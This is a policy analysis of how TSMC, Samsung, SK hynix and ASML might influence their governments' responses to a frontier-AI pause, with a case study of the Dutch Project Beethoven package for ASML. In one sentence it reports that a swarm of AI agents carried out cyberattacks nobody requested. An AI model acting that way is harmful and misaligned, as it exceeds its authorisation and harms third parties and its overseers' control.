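# Political leverage of national chip companies over their governments' AI policy

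## The four companies, their governments and what an AI pause would ask of them

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, depends on hardware from a few suppliers. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the advanced processors used to train and run these models. SK hynix and Samsung Electronics, both South Korean, make most of the fast memory that sits beside those processors. ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines the other three use to print circuits onto silicon. Each is a national champion, a company so important to its home economy that the government treats its success as a national interest.

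In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI laboratories called for slower development of frontier AI. None of those laboratories is Taiwanese, Korean or Dutch, but governments might well need those three countries' help to enforce a slowdown, because chips are much easier to count and withhold than software. It therefore matters how much the four companies shape AI policy in Taipei, Seoul and The Hague. They could resist a pause, meaning an agreed and enforced halt to, or limit on, training more capable frontier models. They could press for dilution, in which a government accepts a rule in principle and then narrows it, delays it or fills it with exemptions. Or they could ask for compensation, such as money, tax relief or guaranteed orders, in return for accepting a loss.

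### What the companies make

TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips other companies design. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI processors, owns no chip factory and sends its designs to TSMC, which builds the chips layer by layer on silicon wafers. High-performance computing, the segment that includes Nvidia's processors, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *TSMC posts strong third-quarter results, but shares drop amid AI selloff*).

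A customer who wanted to leave TSMC would have few alternatives. Samsung and Intel also run advanced foundries, but on a much smaller scale, and the customer would have to rework a chip designed for TSMC's process before either could make it. Even TSMC needs years to bring a new factory into production. It has finished the building for its second Arizona plant and is installing the equipment, but according to Deutscher it doesn't expect mass production there until the third quarter of 2027.

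Processors sit idle while they wait for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens the wait. It is a stack of memory chips, with connections running vertically through it, placed right beside the processor. SK hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. Bloomberg Law's *Samsung to Invest Record $73 Billion in AI Chip Comeback Bid* (2026) described SK hynix as the dominant supplier to Nvidia and Samsung as trying to win back the lead. Buyers test each generation of HBM with their own processors before they order in volume, so a rival cannot quickly replace an existing supplier. There is also little spare supply. Nam's *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026) reported that SK hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030 and that long-term agreements already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

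Both Korean companies belong to chaebol, the family-controlled groups that dominate the country's economy. Samsung Electronics also sells phones, televisions and appliances, but chips earned 106.5 trillion won of its 107.4 trillion won operating profit in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026).

ASML makes lithography machines, which use light to print a circuit pattern from a mask onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Optics shrink the pattern on the way. Machines that use deep ultraviolet light (DUV) handle most layers of most chips, and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon sell them too. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which has a far shorter wavelength. Air and glass absorb EUV, so the machines must operate in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. ASML spent about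 two decades getting this to work, and no other company sells an EUV machine.

ASML had planned to raise its capacity to build lithography machines by 30% in 2027 and perhaps by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). But the company said its planned output would still fall short of demand in both years (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). ASML is furthest from the AI laboratories in this supply chain. It sells to chipmakers, whose customers sell to data-centre operators, so a change in the laboratories' plans would reach ASML last, through the chipmakers' own investment decisions.

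### How large they are at home

All four companies reported record quarters in October 2026. The table draws on Xinhua's report for Samsung, SK hynix's own release (2026), Nordqvist's *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (2026) and trend's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026). As a crude gauge of scale, the last column compares each company's quarterly revenue with one quarter of its home country's 2024 gross domestic product. The full-year totals were roughly 2,550 trillion won for South Korea, NT$25.5 trillion for Taiwan and €1.13 trillion for the Netherlands.

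| Company | Revenue, July–September 2026 | Net profit | Revenue against a quarter of 2024 GDP | Source for revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Electronics | 195.3 trillion won | 75.1 trillion won | about 31% | Xinhua |
| SK hynix | 104.6 trillion won | 39.8 trillion won | about 16% | SK hynix |
| TSMC | NT$1,494 billion ($46.7 billion) | NT$763 billion | about 23% | Nordqvist |
| ASML | €11.66 billion | €4.96 billion | about 4% | trend |

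These ratios overstate the companies' shares of GDP, because revenue counts everything a company sells, including what it buys in and what it makes in plants abroad, whereas GDP counts only value added at home. The economies have also grown since 2024, which makes the percentages too high. They still show a difference of kind. At the exchange rate in Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics smashes records with Q3 operating profit* (2026), the two Korean companies together took in about $225 billion in three months, too much for any Korean finance minister to treat them as one industry among many. SK hynix's revenue had more than quadrupled in a year, so much of this dependence is very new.

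ASML's sales, by contrast, are small relative to the Dutch economy, although it is Europe's most valuable listed company, as trend noted. If a Dutch government gives way to ASML, it is more likely to do so for fear of losing the country's only world-leading technology company than because the national accounts depend on next quarter's sales.

### Three ways a company can move a government

Political scientists have described several ways that a company's size can lead to political influence. Charles Lindblom gave the classic account of one of them in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, he argued, businesses decide what to build, where to build it and how many people to hire, but voters hold the government responsible for the results. A government can forbid a company's actions but cannot order it to invest, so it has to offer inducements. Officials therefore listen to business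 more closely than to any other group, even before anyone lobbies them. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business. Later writers use the term structural power for the influence a company has, even when it asks for nothing, because the economy depends on its investment.

In March 2026 Samsung said it would spend more than 110 trillion won on chip capacity and research that year, 22% more than the year before, Bloomberg Law reported. A minister in Seoul considering a rule that might disrupt the plan knows that figure without Samsung having to raise it. Ministers can also see the stakes in share prices. In mid-October a post on X about the debts of CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI computing, triggered a sell-off in AI stocks. Samsung and SK hynix fell by more than 8%, and TSMC by 2%, Deutscher reported. A government announcement that cut expected spending on AI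 could plausibly do the same, and Korean savers would see the losses within a day.

Structural power is hard to distinguish from agreement. If the South Korean government does what suits Samsung, it may be yielding to the company, or it may want chip exports for its own reasons. Structural power also does not always prevail. David Vogel showed in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) that American business lost a long series of regulatory fights in the late 1960s and early 1970s, although its structural position was no weaker than before. The most useful cases for judging a company's leverage are therefore those in which the company and its government wanted different things.

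Companies can also leave. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two options for people who are unhappy with a firm, an organisation or a state. They can go elsewhere, which he called exit, or complain and try to change things, which he called voice. Complaints carry more weight when the other side believes the complainer could go. A chip company makes an exit threat when it states or hints that it is ready to grow or move abroad if policy does not suit it. In early 2024 ASML's then chief executive, Peter Wennink, used the prospect of exit to strengthen his voice when he warned that Dutch limits on skilled migrants could push the company to expand somewhere else.

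Whether such a threat works depends on how much the company and the government need each other. Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke compared the American and British bank rescues of 2008 in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts in the United Kingdom and the United States* (2014). The US government could make healthy banks accept public money on terms that suited the taxpayer, because those banks depended on the American market. HSBC could refuse the British government because it earned most of its money outside Britain. By that measure the chip companies look strong, since nearly all their customers are abroad. But a bank can move its business far more easily than TSMC can move a cluster of factories and the engineers who run them. TSMC's $265 billion investment in Arizona shows that it can grow abroad at great expense, but not that it could do without Taiwan.

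Lobbying power is influence gained through deliberate effort, such as meetings, trade associations, campaigns and the hiring of former officials. Culpepper explained in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) when that effort works. He studied fights over corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that managers usually won while the public paid no attention. The subject was technical, legislators deferred to the managers' expertise, and the work took place in informal committees. Once voters began to care, politicians had reasons to rely less on the experts, and the managers' advantage shrank.

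South Korea's chip industry ran into this when it asked for research engineers to be exempt from the country's 52-hour limit on weekly work. The request concerned a narrow point of labour law, but unions treated it as an attack on the limit itself, and legislators then had to answer to both the unions and the industry. An AI pause would start out with a great deal of public attention. The detailed rules for carrying it out, such as which chips count and who holds the licences, would probably get very little, and Culpepper's findings suggest that the companies would have the most influence over those rules.

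### Three different things people call a pause

Much of the argument about a pause runs together three measures that would affect a chip company in quite different ways.

A slowdown lets training continue at a controlled pace. Laboratories might have to wait between models, pass outside tests or show that safety work has kept up with capability. They would still buy chips, and may use more of them per model for testing and safety research.

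A halt on frontier training would forbid training runs above some level of capability or computing power. The best-known early call for one came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Companies also use AI chips to answer users' questions and run existing models as agents. A halt would not restrict those uses, and demand for them might keep growing, but it would still change what buyers expect to need in later years.

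A limit on chips restricts making or selling the hardware, or lets it go only to places that inspectors can watch. It is the only one of the three measures that directly affects chip orders. Under a slowdown or a training halt, orders change only if customers change them, and contracts delay those changes. SK hynix has committed much of its output for two years ahead, and trend reported that some of ASML's customers already want to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

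The companies still have reason to care about the milder measures. According to Xinhua, Samsung told investors in October that it expected competition for AI leadership to raise spending on AI infrastructure. Pacing proposals aim to reduce that competition. A slowdown would weaken the basis for Samsung's forecast, though it would not cancel existing orders.

The measures would also require different things of governments. The Taiwanese, South Korean and Dutch governments could welcome a slowdown among American laboratories without acting themselves, since none of the leading laboratories is under their jurisdiction. To limit chips, they would have to use their own laws and licensing officers. They have some practice at this through export controls, which forbid or license the sale of listed goods and technology to certain countries. For example, the Netherlands has never let ASML ship an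 EUV machine to China.

### What is on the table

The most prominent proposal is a slowdown. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published it on 12 September 2026; several rival chief executives agreed within hours, while Nvidia's objected. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for urgency. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He set out three steps, with a different actor responsible for each:

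- Each frontier company takes in outside evaluators with access like an employee's, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would have to help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
- The United States and other democracies seek an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

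Chip companies have no part in any of these steps. Their governments appear only in the last, among the "other democratic governments".

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined American legislation. It called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and set out five principles for companies at or near the frontier, which Parekh (2026) summarised in *AI*. Companies would assess risks whenever a frontier model starts training or goes into internal use. Government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as releases. Evaluators would work inside the laboratories. Companies would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help improve the next one. A model that crossed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety could not go ahead.

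Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes passages that put the waiting period at perhaps 60 to 90 days at first and would let an agency lengthen it substantially. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, and Parekh reported that it has also postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Häggström, who wants development to stop altogether, calculated that 14-day waits over six generations of models would delay development by less than three months in total. This is reassuring for chipmakers, because delays of weeks are short compared with supply agreements that run for years.

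Amodei's one demand that affects hardware is that Washington maintain export controls while it talks to China. According to Parekh's summary, he wants them tightened. The chip companies would lose sales in China but keep their orders from Western AI companies.

Bills in the US Congress show the same division. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and forbid them to release a model otherwise. The duty falls on AI developers and one American department. The MATCH Act would extend American controls on chipmaking equipment for China to suppliers in allied countries, chiefly ASML, and the Dutch government would have to decide whether to cooperate. Its purpose is to hold back China's chip industry,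 and it would not slow American AI laboratories.

Proposals to restrict chips in order to stop frontier AI come from outside government. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 computing operations, roughly a twentieth of what outsiders estimate GPT-4 required. To make the ban verifiable, members would move AI chips in clusters equal to 16 or more of Nvidia's H100 processors into registered, monitored sites, and would track newly made chips. Scher and his colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

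Much of the work of enforcing a pause would fall to the chip companies' governments. Inspectors would need access to TSMC's production records, and South Korea would probably have to account for HBM, since counting memory stacks helps to check the number of processors. Chip orders would depend on how much computing the members still allowed. Few states recognise Taiwan, so it could hardly sign as an ordinary party and would have to take part through its own export law or an arrangement with Washington.

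## Three views of who sets policy: the company, the state or Washington

Whether Taipei, Seoul and The Hague would do that work depends on who makes their chip policy, which scholars dispute. Some think a government that depends on one giant company ends up following it. Others think governments back their chip companies to serve their own goals, and overrule them when those goals conflict with the companies' interests. A third group thinks the United States may be able to override both company and government, because its technology, customers and military protection matter so much to all three countries.

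### The company leads

The company-led view builds on Lindblom's account of the privileged position of business. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, concluded that the fear of losing investment matters most at the start of the policy process, when officials decide which options to consider. Lobbying matters more later, when legislators settle the details of a bill.

Fairfield (2015), in *Structural power in comparative political economy*, argued that structural power depends on companies' actual weight in the economy and on how policymakers expect them to react. An official in Seoul who fears Samsung's reaction might therefore remove the harsher clauses from a draft chip treaty, even if Samsung could have tolerated them.

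*Structural lobbying power* (2026) offers some support, based on a survey of what interest group leaders in eight European polities thought they had achieved during the Covid-19 pandemic. Larger organisations said they got more of what they wanted, even when they hardly lobbied. Business groups and economically important sectors also reported more success on pandemic measures. But the respondents were judging their own success, and a large organisation that got its way without asking may have wanted what the government had already planned.

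Polat (2025) argued in *The Developmental State and Taiwan's Semiconductor Industry*, a master's thesis at National Chengchi University in Taipei, that TSMC has outgrown the Taiwanese state that created it. Political economists use the term developmental state for a government that steers industrialisation by choosing sectors, directing credit and setting targets for companies. In Polat's view, the term no longer describes Taiwan's dealings with TSMC, since markets and international business interests now drive the company's strategy and the government "often follows TSMC's lead". Polat relied on interviews with business figures, including former TSMC employees, who are better placed to see how the company makes decisions than how the cabinet does.

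Taiwan's chip companies began to quarrel with the state early on. The Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a state laboratory, had developed chip technology and spun off companies to use it, including TSMC. According to Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan's Chip Dominance*, established companies objected strongly when ITRI launched a plan in 1990 to develop more advanced chips. The chairman of UMC, itself an ITRI spin-off, complained that government subsidies would help new spin-offs compete. The companies now had interests of their own but could not yet impose them on the state, and ITRI spun off another chipmaker, Vanguard International Semiconductor, in 1994.

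In South Korea, the company-led view rests on governments' failure to curb the chaebol. Euromoney's *South Korea misses its chance for economic overhaul*, published before the presidential election of March 2022, reported that the chaebol had fended off pledges by three governments in a row to reduce their reach in the economy. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *South Korea's Chaebol Challenge*, likewise calls their influence over politics "extraordinary". But Hyung-a Kim, a scholar of Korean politics whom Euromoney quoted, describes a coalition between government and chaebol, which suggests that each has something to gain from the other. The chaebol also had every reason to defend their own reach in those fights, and they might not care as much, or win as easily, over how fast American laboratories may train their models.

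Hacker and Pierson add that companies have less structural power when their assets are hard to move, as chip factories are. The company-led view is therefore more convincing about the next factory, which could go to the United States, than about those already running.

### The state leads

Much of the same history supports the opposite conclusion. Sohn Ki-young's Korean-language study *State–Business Relations beyond the Developmental State* traces the founding of TSMC and credits the state with the pure foundry model. Officials, state researchers and companies built the business together when it needed a great deal of money and could easily have failed. By 2023, Sohn writes, chip production accounted for 15% of Taiwan's GDP.

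South Korea's government has supported the chaebol since the early 1960s, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Alice Amsden's *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), a classic study of the country's industrialisation, stressed that companies had to meet performance targets, above all for exports, in return for cheap credit and protection. The government let poor performers fail. No Korean government today could treat Samsung that way. But a government that can no longer discipline companies can still have its own reasons for supporting them, such as defence, growth or the wish to catch up with the United States and China in AI.

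Liu's *Beyond the Silicon Shield* describes how Taiwan's foreign ministry, short of formal allies, has made cooperation on chips and other technology central to its diplomacy. Taiwanese officials present the island to Washington as a "battery" for American re-industrialisation. The shield in the title is the idea that the United States would defend Taiwan because it needs Taiwan's chips. Critics in Taiwan worry that too much production abroad could weaken that protection. Senior science officials therefore want the most advanced research to stay on the island, and the N-2 rule requires chip technology used abroad to be two generations behind the best at home. The government's worries about war and alliances can conflict with a company's plans for growth.

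The boldest claim for the state-led view is that companies struggle to oppose a policy once politicians treat an economic question as a matter of national security. In *Securitized political economy, investment regulation and business influence in a geoeconomic era*, Bauerle Danzman (2025) asked why global companies, which most theories regard as very powerful, had done so little to stop new restrictions on trade and investment. She traced the making of a 2018 American law that tightened the screening of foreign investment. Its sponsors presented it as essential to national security, and companies that disliked parts of it found it difficult to oppose openly. They were also unsure what the law would cost them. Some took no part in the debate, while others worked quietly through trade associations.

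She studies a single American law and limits her theory to companies that had not thought of themselves as part of the defence industry. Chipmakers have dealt with security arguments for years. They would also know quite precisely how much a limit on chip sales would cost them, which gives them more reason to fight than the companies in her study had. Security arguments could favour either side in a debate about a pause. If ministers believed that frontier AI endangered the country, Samsung would find it hard to object to a pause in public. But ministers who feared falling behind would protect chip production on security grounds, and Samsung would get what it wanted without having to persuade anyone.

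### Telling influence from shared interest

That last possibility again shows how hard it is to distinguish structural power from agreement. Hacker and Pierson wrote their article largely to address this problem, which had confused a long dispute over whether American employers shaped the early welfare state.

The final vote on a policy can be a misleading measure of a chip company's influence. Suppose a government could respond to frontier AI with anything from a polite statement to the registration of every AI chip. If the cabinet debates only two mild measures and picks the stricter one, the company seems to have lost. But if the government had already ruled out severe measures for fear of harming the company, the company won on the more important question. A company's public statements can also mislead. If it expects a strict law, it may support a moderate one it dislikes, and historians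 may later conclude wrongly that it was behind the law from the start.

Their remedy is to look at many decisions and ask whether the pattern fits the company's interests better than it fits other explanations. Before the Depression, American social policy was mostly a matter for the states, each of which feared losing business to its neighbours. Laws to compensate injured workers spread fast from 1910, when 95% of employers questioned by the National Association of Manufacturers favoured automatic compensation. Pensions for mothers also spread, as they cost little and hardly affected the labour market. Old-age pensions were likely to be expensive, and by 1929 only six states had them, with about 1,000 recipients nationwide. The Depression then moved the decision to the federal government. Companies could not escape a national law by moving to another state, and Congress passed the Social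 Security Act.

The same comparison would work for chip companies. If Samsung's interests explain South Korean policy, the government would be cautious about AI rules that reduce chip sales and relaxed about rules that don't. If the government resists both equally, something other than Samsung's sales probably explains its policy.

Researchers have other methods, but none is sufficient alone. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) distinguishes three. Process-tracing follows a decision step by step through documents and interviews, but policymakers who fear a company's reaction rarely write that down. Asking participants who they think had influence reveals reputations, which may be out of date or flattering. Comparing what a group wanted with what it got is easier at scale, but on its own it cannot show whether the group influenced the decision, policymakers already agreed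 with it, or it was lucky.

### Washington leads

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman developed the theory that best supports the Washington-led view. *Weaponised interdependence* (2019) opens with the 2018 American sanctions on Iran, many of which applied to foreign companies that might have no presence in the United States. France's finance minister protested that America was not the world's economic policeman, and Farrell and Newman wanted to explain how it could still act like one.

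Farrell and Newman base their explanation on the shape of economic networks. Newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, since that is efficient and everyone else is there. Over time, a few hubs come to handle most of the traffic, and nobody can easily leave unless many others leave at the same time. Businesses build hubs to save money, but a government with authority over one can use it to watch what passes through. They call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe every inmate. The government can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

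To do this, a government needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that allow it to give the necessary orders. Farrell and Newman illustrated this with two cases. Through SWIFT, the Belgian-based financial messaging network, the United States and its allies could obtain information and also exclude a country, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could collect information without its allies' consent, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other states be cut off.

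The theory is difficult to apply to chips because the most important hubs are in Veldhoven and Hsinchu. Taken literally, it gives the leverage to the Dutch and Taiwanese governments. Liu doubts this for Taiwan, which in his account operates the system's most sensitive factories but controls few of its chokepoints. Much of the design software and equipment comes from American companies, and American export law can apply to foreign products that use this technology. *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* (Van der Lugt, 2024) gives an example. Four months after the Dutch government had settled which DUV machines ASML could no longer sell to China without a licence, Washington lowered its threshold for American content from 25% to zero and restricted older models as well.

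An earlier essay by Farrell and Newman (2016), *Behind Structural Power Lies Structuring Power*, bears directly on the company-led view. It points out that a company's structural power depends on having somewhere else to go, and that governments can remove that option by extending their rules abroad, an ability it calls structuring power. ASML could move its headquarters out of the Netherlands and still face American law. But businesses can also shape the rules. In an example from the essay, they used their influence over international accounting standards to reduce the differences between European and American rules, which made it easier for them to operate in either place.

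The Netherlands had some influence over its export controls despite American pressure. Van Veen (2024), in *Small state influence in high stakes games*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, examined official documents and ministers' statements on the controls of 2019 to 2023. Every change in Dutch policy followed an American change or request, but the Dutch did not simply copy the American rules. Ministers reminded Washington how much it needed ASML and used superior technical knowledge to limit the controls to the most advanced DUV machines. Van Veen concluded that ASML both strengthened and weakened the Dutch position. The company was worth bargaining over, but other EU members had no equivalent and little wish to anger China for the sake of a Dutch company.

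American requests may not explain all of this. Van Veen also cites an October 2020 analysis in which the Dutch defence ministry advised against selling EUV machines to China, because they could help it build advanced weapons. The ministry relied partly on American intelligence, but its concern for Dutch and NATO security was surely real. The problem of shared interest also arises between governments. Van der Lugt, who was arguing for a European response, calls the same events coercion and says Washington even brought its support for Ukraine into the talks.

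American leverage may also weaken with use. Small Wars Journal's *Economic War Comes of Age* (2026) summarises a warning from Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations that overusing this leverage could erode the foundations of American power, and that success requires sustained coordination with allies. *The Weaponized World Economy*, a more recent Foreign Affairs article by Farrell and Newman, adds that other powers now have their own chokepoints.

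### What each view expects of a pause

Suppose first that the United States proposes the pause. If the companies set policy, each government's response should depend on how much the pause would cost its company. The government would accept a slowdown that didn't affect chip orders, but would respond to a limit on chip sales by asking for exemptions, delay and money, perhaps before the company had said anything. If each state sets its own policy, the cost to the company would be a poor predictor of the government's response. Taiwan might accept heavy losses at TSMC to keep American military support. South Korea might object even to a slowdown that cost Samsung nothing, because it wanted its AI developers to be free to catch up. If Washington sets policy, all three governments would go along. They would bargain over scope and timing, as the Dutch did, and then adopt rules similar to the American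 ones.

Responses to a pause that other countries proposed against American wishes would be harder to interpret. A government would refuse to limit chips whether it followed its company or feared Washington, so a refusal would reveal little. Only a government with its own reasons would join, as the Dutch might do as part of a European agreement even if ASML objected. A single acceptance would therefore count against both the company-led and the Washington-led views.

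American leverage might be weaker in this case than the Iranian and Dutch examples suggest. Chokepoints are useful for cutting off supply, but here Washington would want ASML and TSMC to keep supplying machines and chips. Withholding American parts and software could hardly force them to, since it would stop production. Washington would have to threaten something else, such as tariffs or reduced military support.

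An agreement between Washington and Beijing would change the situation again. Van Veen describes how small states hedge between rival great powers, keeping up relations with both so as not to depend on either. They cannot do that when the rivals agree. On the Washington-led view, governments would then comply quickly and with little bargaining. On the company-led view, the companies could no longer gain much by relocating, because the two leading AI powers would both be restricting demand. But their factories would still employ people and pay taxes at home, so their governments would press hard for compensation. On the state-led view, governments would judge the agreement by its terms. Seoul might welcome a pause that bound American and Chinese laboratories but left smaller Korean ones room to grow. Taipei might worry about what else the two powers had agreed.

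### Evidence that would decide between them

The three views differ on whether a company's threat to leave can change policy or only bring in money. Payments are weak evidence that a threat was real. *Explaining deference* (Bauerle Danzman and Slaski, 2021) examines why governments offer foreign investors tax incentives despite strong evidence that these hardly affect where companies locate. Project Beethoven, the Dutch spending package for ASML's home region, could likewise show either real leverage or an anxious government. The company-led view would have better evidence if a government, after a threat, dropped a restriction that it had wanted for its own reasons and that its voters supported. If the government paid for roads and housing but kept the restriction, the threat would have brought in money without changing policy.

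Economic weight may also fail against organised opposition. In Chile, according to *Structural Power in Latin America* (2016), a student movement with wide support broke the implicit veto that business had held over tax policy and opened the way to the 2014 tax reform. But the movement did not mobilise for the reform while the government was working it out, and business won important concessions. If the company-led view is right, chip companies should have won at least some of the cases in which they publicly asked for something that unions, voters or local residents opposed. Cases in which a company lost the public argument but then recovered much of what it wanted in the detailed rules would also support that view.

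The best measure of whether a company and its government can together hold out against Washington is how far the government's final policy differed from Washington's first request, and for how long, rather than whether they eventually agreed. Van Veen could not fully measure this difference because many documents on the negotiations remain secret. The Dutch rule on DUV machines was narrower than the American one, which suggests real bargaining power, but it stayed narrower for only four months. A narrower rule that lasted for years, under an American administration that cared about the matter, would be much stronger evidence against the Washington-led view.

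Governments' stated reasons for rejecting a slowdown are the hardest evidence to interpret. If ministers talk about chip exports, investment plans and share prices, they are giving reasons that a chip company would give. If they talk about national AI models, defence or competition with China, the reasons are more likely their own, although a government protecting a company might prefer to talk about national security. Timing helps, because corporate influence is not needed to explain a position that a government held before its chip company spoke or before AI made the company rich. Comparison with countries that have no giant chip company also helps. If their governments give the same reasons for rejecting a slowdown, TSMC, Samsung, SK hynix and ASML are probably not why Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands reject one.

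## ASML and the Netherlands: what the threat to grow abroad won

In early 2024 ASML wanted foreign engineers, stable taxes and room to build, while the Dutch parliament was moving towards fewer migrants and higher taxes on business. The company hinted that it might build its next factories abroad, and within weeks the government announced €2.51 billion for transport, homes and training. The dispute was not about AI, but it is the best evidence of how far the Dutch state will go to keep ASML growing at home.

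### From the election to Operation Beethoven

Mark Rutte's coalition collapsed over migration in July 2023 and stayed on as a caretaker cabinet. In November, Geert Wilders's anti-immigration Party for Freedom won the most seats. While talks on a new government dragged on for months, parliament passed measures that worried large companies. More than a dozen of them were considering moving operations abroad, according to Reuters' *Dutch will spend $2.7 billion on improving infrastructure to keep ASML*. They objected to a new tax on share buybacks and to limits on deducting investments, and many found policy too unpredictable. Shell and Unilever had already moved their headquarters to London after an earlier government broke a promise to scrap a tax on dividends.

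ASML hires engineers from all over the world. It opposed a cut in the tax break for skilled migrants, and feared limits on labour migration and on foreign students at Dutch universities. It also argued that the government had invested too little in the roads, housing and electricity grid around Eindhoven, where ASML has its headquarters in the suburb of Veldhoven.

Peter Wennink, who was about to retire as ASML's chief executive, said in interviews that the company might grow elsewhere. On 24 January the financial daily *Het Financieele Dagblad* headlined one interview with his remark that the expansion could happen here, but also somewhere else. *Vragen Inge van Dijk*, a transcript from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, records a Christian Democrat MP questioning the economic affairs minister about a similar headline. On 6 March *De Telegraaf* revealed that the cabinet was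 running a secret operation, code-named Beethoven, to keep ASML in the country. The next day Sneller, Podt and Van Dijk (2024), three MPs from two centrist parties, asked ministers whether they agreed that ASML's departure had to be prevented at all costs.

The cabinet published its package on 28 March and wrote to ASML the same day. In that letter, the Dutch government's *Investeringen in ondernemingsklimaat microchipsector* (2024), it reviewed the company's complaints and the proposed remedies, then expressed the "hope and expectation" that ASML would expand in the Netherlands and keep its legal, tax and actual headquarters there. ASML welcomed the plans but promised nothing in return. Reuters reported the company as saying that the decision was "not if we (will) stay, but where we (will) grow". The government's only safeguard was a statement in its public summary that it would adjust its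 own commitment if the industry's investment plans changed.

### Where the money goes

The figures below come from the Dutch government's *Innovatiebeleid* (2024), its letter to parliament of 28 March, and the spending table attached to it. All amounts are in millions of euros and cover the years to 2030.

| Purpose | State | Region and companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training technical staff for the chip industry | 450 | 225 | 675 |
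| Technology lessons in schools (Techkwadraat) | 352 | – | 352 |
| Transport | 718 | 340 | 1,058 |
| Housing | 212.5 | 212.5 | 425 |
| Consultation platform with the industry | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| Total | 1,733 | 777.5 | 2,510.5 |

From 2031 the state also pays about €80 million a year for training. The transport money is for a larger interchange at Eindhoven's main station, a fast bus line to Veldhoven, the ring road, and smaller works such as cycle routes. The housing money should bring forward 17,000 extra homes and 2,280 student units.

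Most of the money goes to the Eindhoven region, which calls itself Brainport, and some of the training money goes to Delft, Twente and Groningen. None of it is a payment to ASML. Houtzager (2024), in *Project Beethoven*, contrasts this with the United States and China, which subsidised leading chip companies directly, and notes that the European Union regulates such subsidies heavily. ASML hardly needed a subsidy, since its net profit in the third quarter of 2026 alone was nearly twice the whole package. It lacked things a company cannot easily buy for itself, such as a motorway, a grid connection or a building permit.

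ASML is paying part of the bill itself. The agreement between state and region set no amount for companies. Computable, a Dutch technology news site, reported that in December 2024 twelve companies, including ASML, Philips and NXP, promised €219 million over twelve years. That is a little over a quarter of the share assigned to the region and companies, though spread over a longer period. A year later ASML (2025) committed another €93 million to the transport projects. It is also helping to pay for 1,085 affordable homes. Most of these are for people who depend on social housing rather than for its own staff, as ASML (2024) emphasizes in its announcement.

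### What ASML did next

In April 2024, within about a month of the package, ASML signed a letter of intent with Eindhoven for a large expansion at Brainport Industries Campus, on the edge of the city. Techzine's *ASML to build large new campus in Eindhoven* (2026) adds that the city bought part of the campus in January 2025 to keep long-term control over its development.

The bargaining continued after the letter of intent. In February 2025 Wennink's successor, Christophe Fouquet, said on television that ASML needed clarity within two to three years about conditions for growth. Postma and Beljaarts (2025), an MP's written questions with the economic affairs minister's answers, shows how seriously the government took this. The minister answered Fouquet's complaints about electricity and nitrogen one by one, and said he was confident that ASML would get its power connection in time. Nitrogen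 matters because Dutch courts have restricted emissions near protected nature areas, which has blocked permits for building projects across the country.

ASML got its permits in March 2026. The city council approved the zoning change by 35 votes to 6, and the province granted a nitrogen permit that Roos (2026) called exceptional in *ASML’s BIC expansion gets the final green light*. Construction began on 8 September, with Prime Minister Rob Jetten at the ceremony.

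In March, ASML hoped to have 5,000 employees on the site by early 2028. By September, ASML (2026) expected to complete the first phase in 2029, with room for at least 3,000 people, most of them from teams moving out of existing buildings. The campus could eventually hold 20,000 workplaces, "depending on future requirements". The government has the investment it wanted, but ASML has kept control over how much it builds and when.

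### What the region had by late 2026

The campus has progressed much faster than the public works around it. The Dutch government's *Voortgang Convenant Beethoven* (2026), a progress letter of 18 November, still gives the total budget as €2.51 billion to 2030. But much of the money took a long time to reach projects.

The state awarded a first €80.9 million for training in 2025 and 2026, according to the Dutch government's *Innovatiebeleid* (2025), and a second round is due in the summer of 2027. The four regions expected to train about 33,000 technicians, fewer than the 38,000 extra technicians the industry says it needs by 2030.

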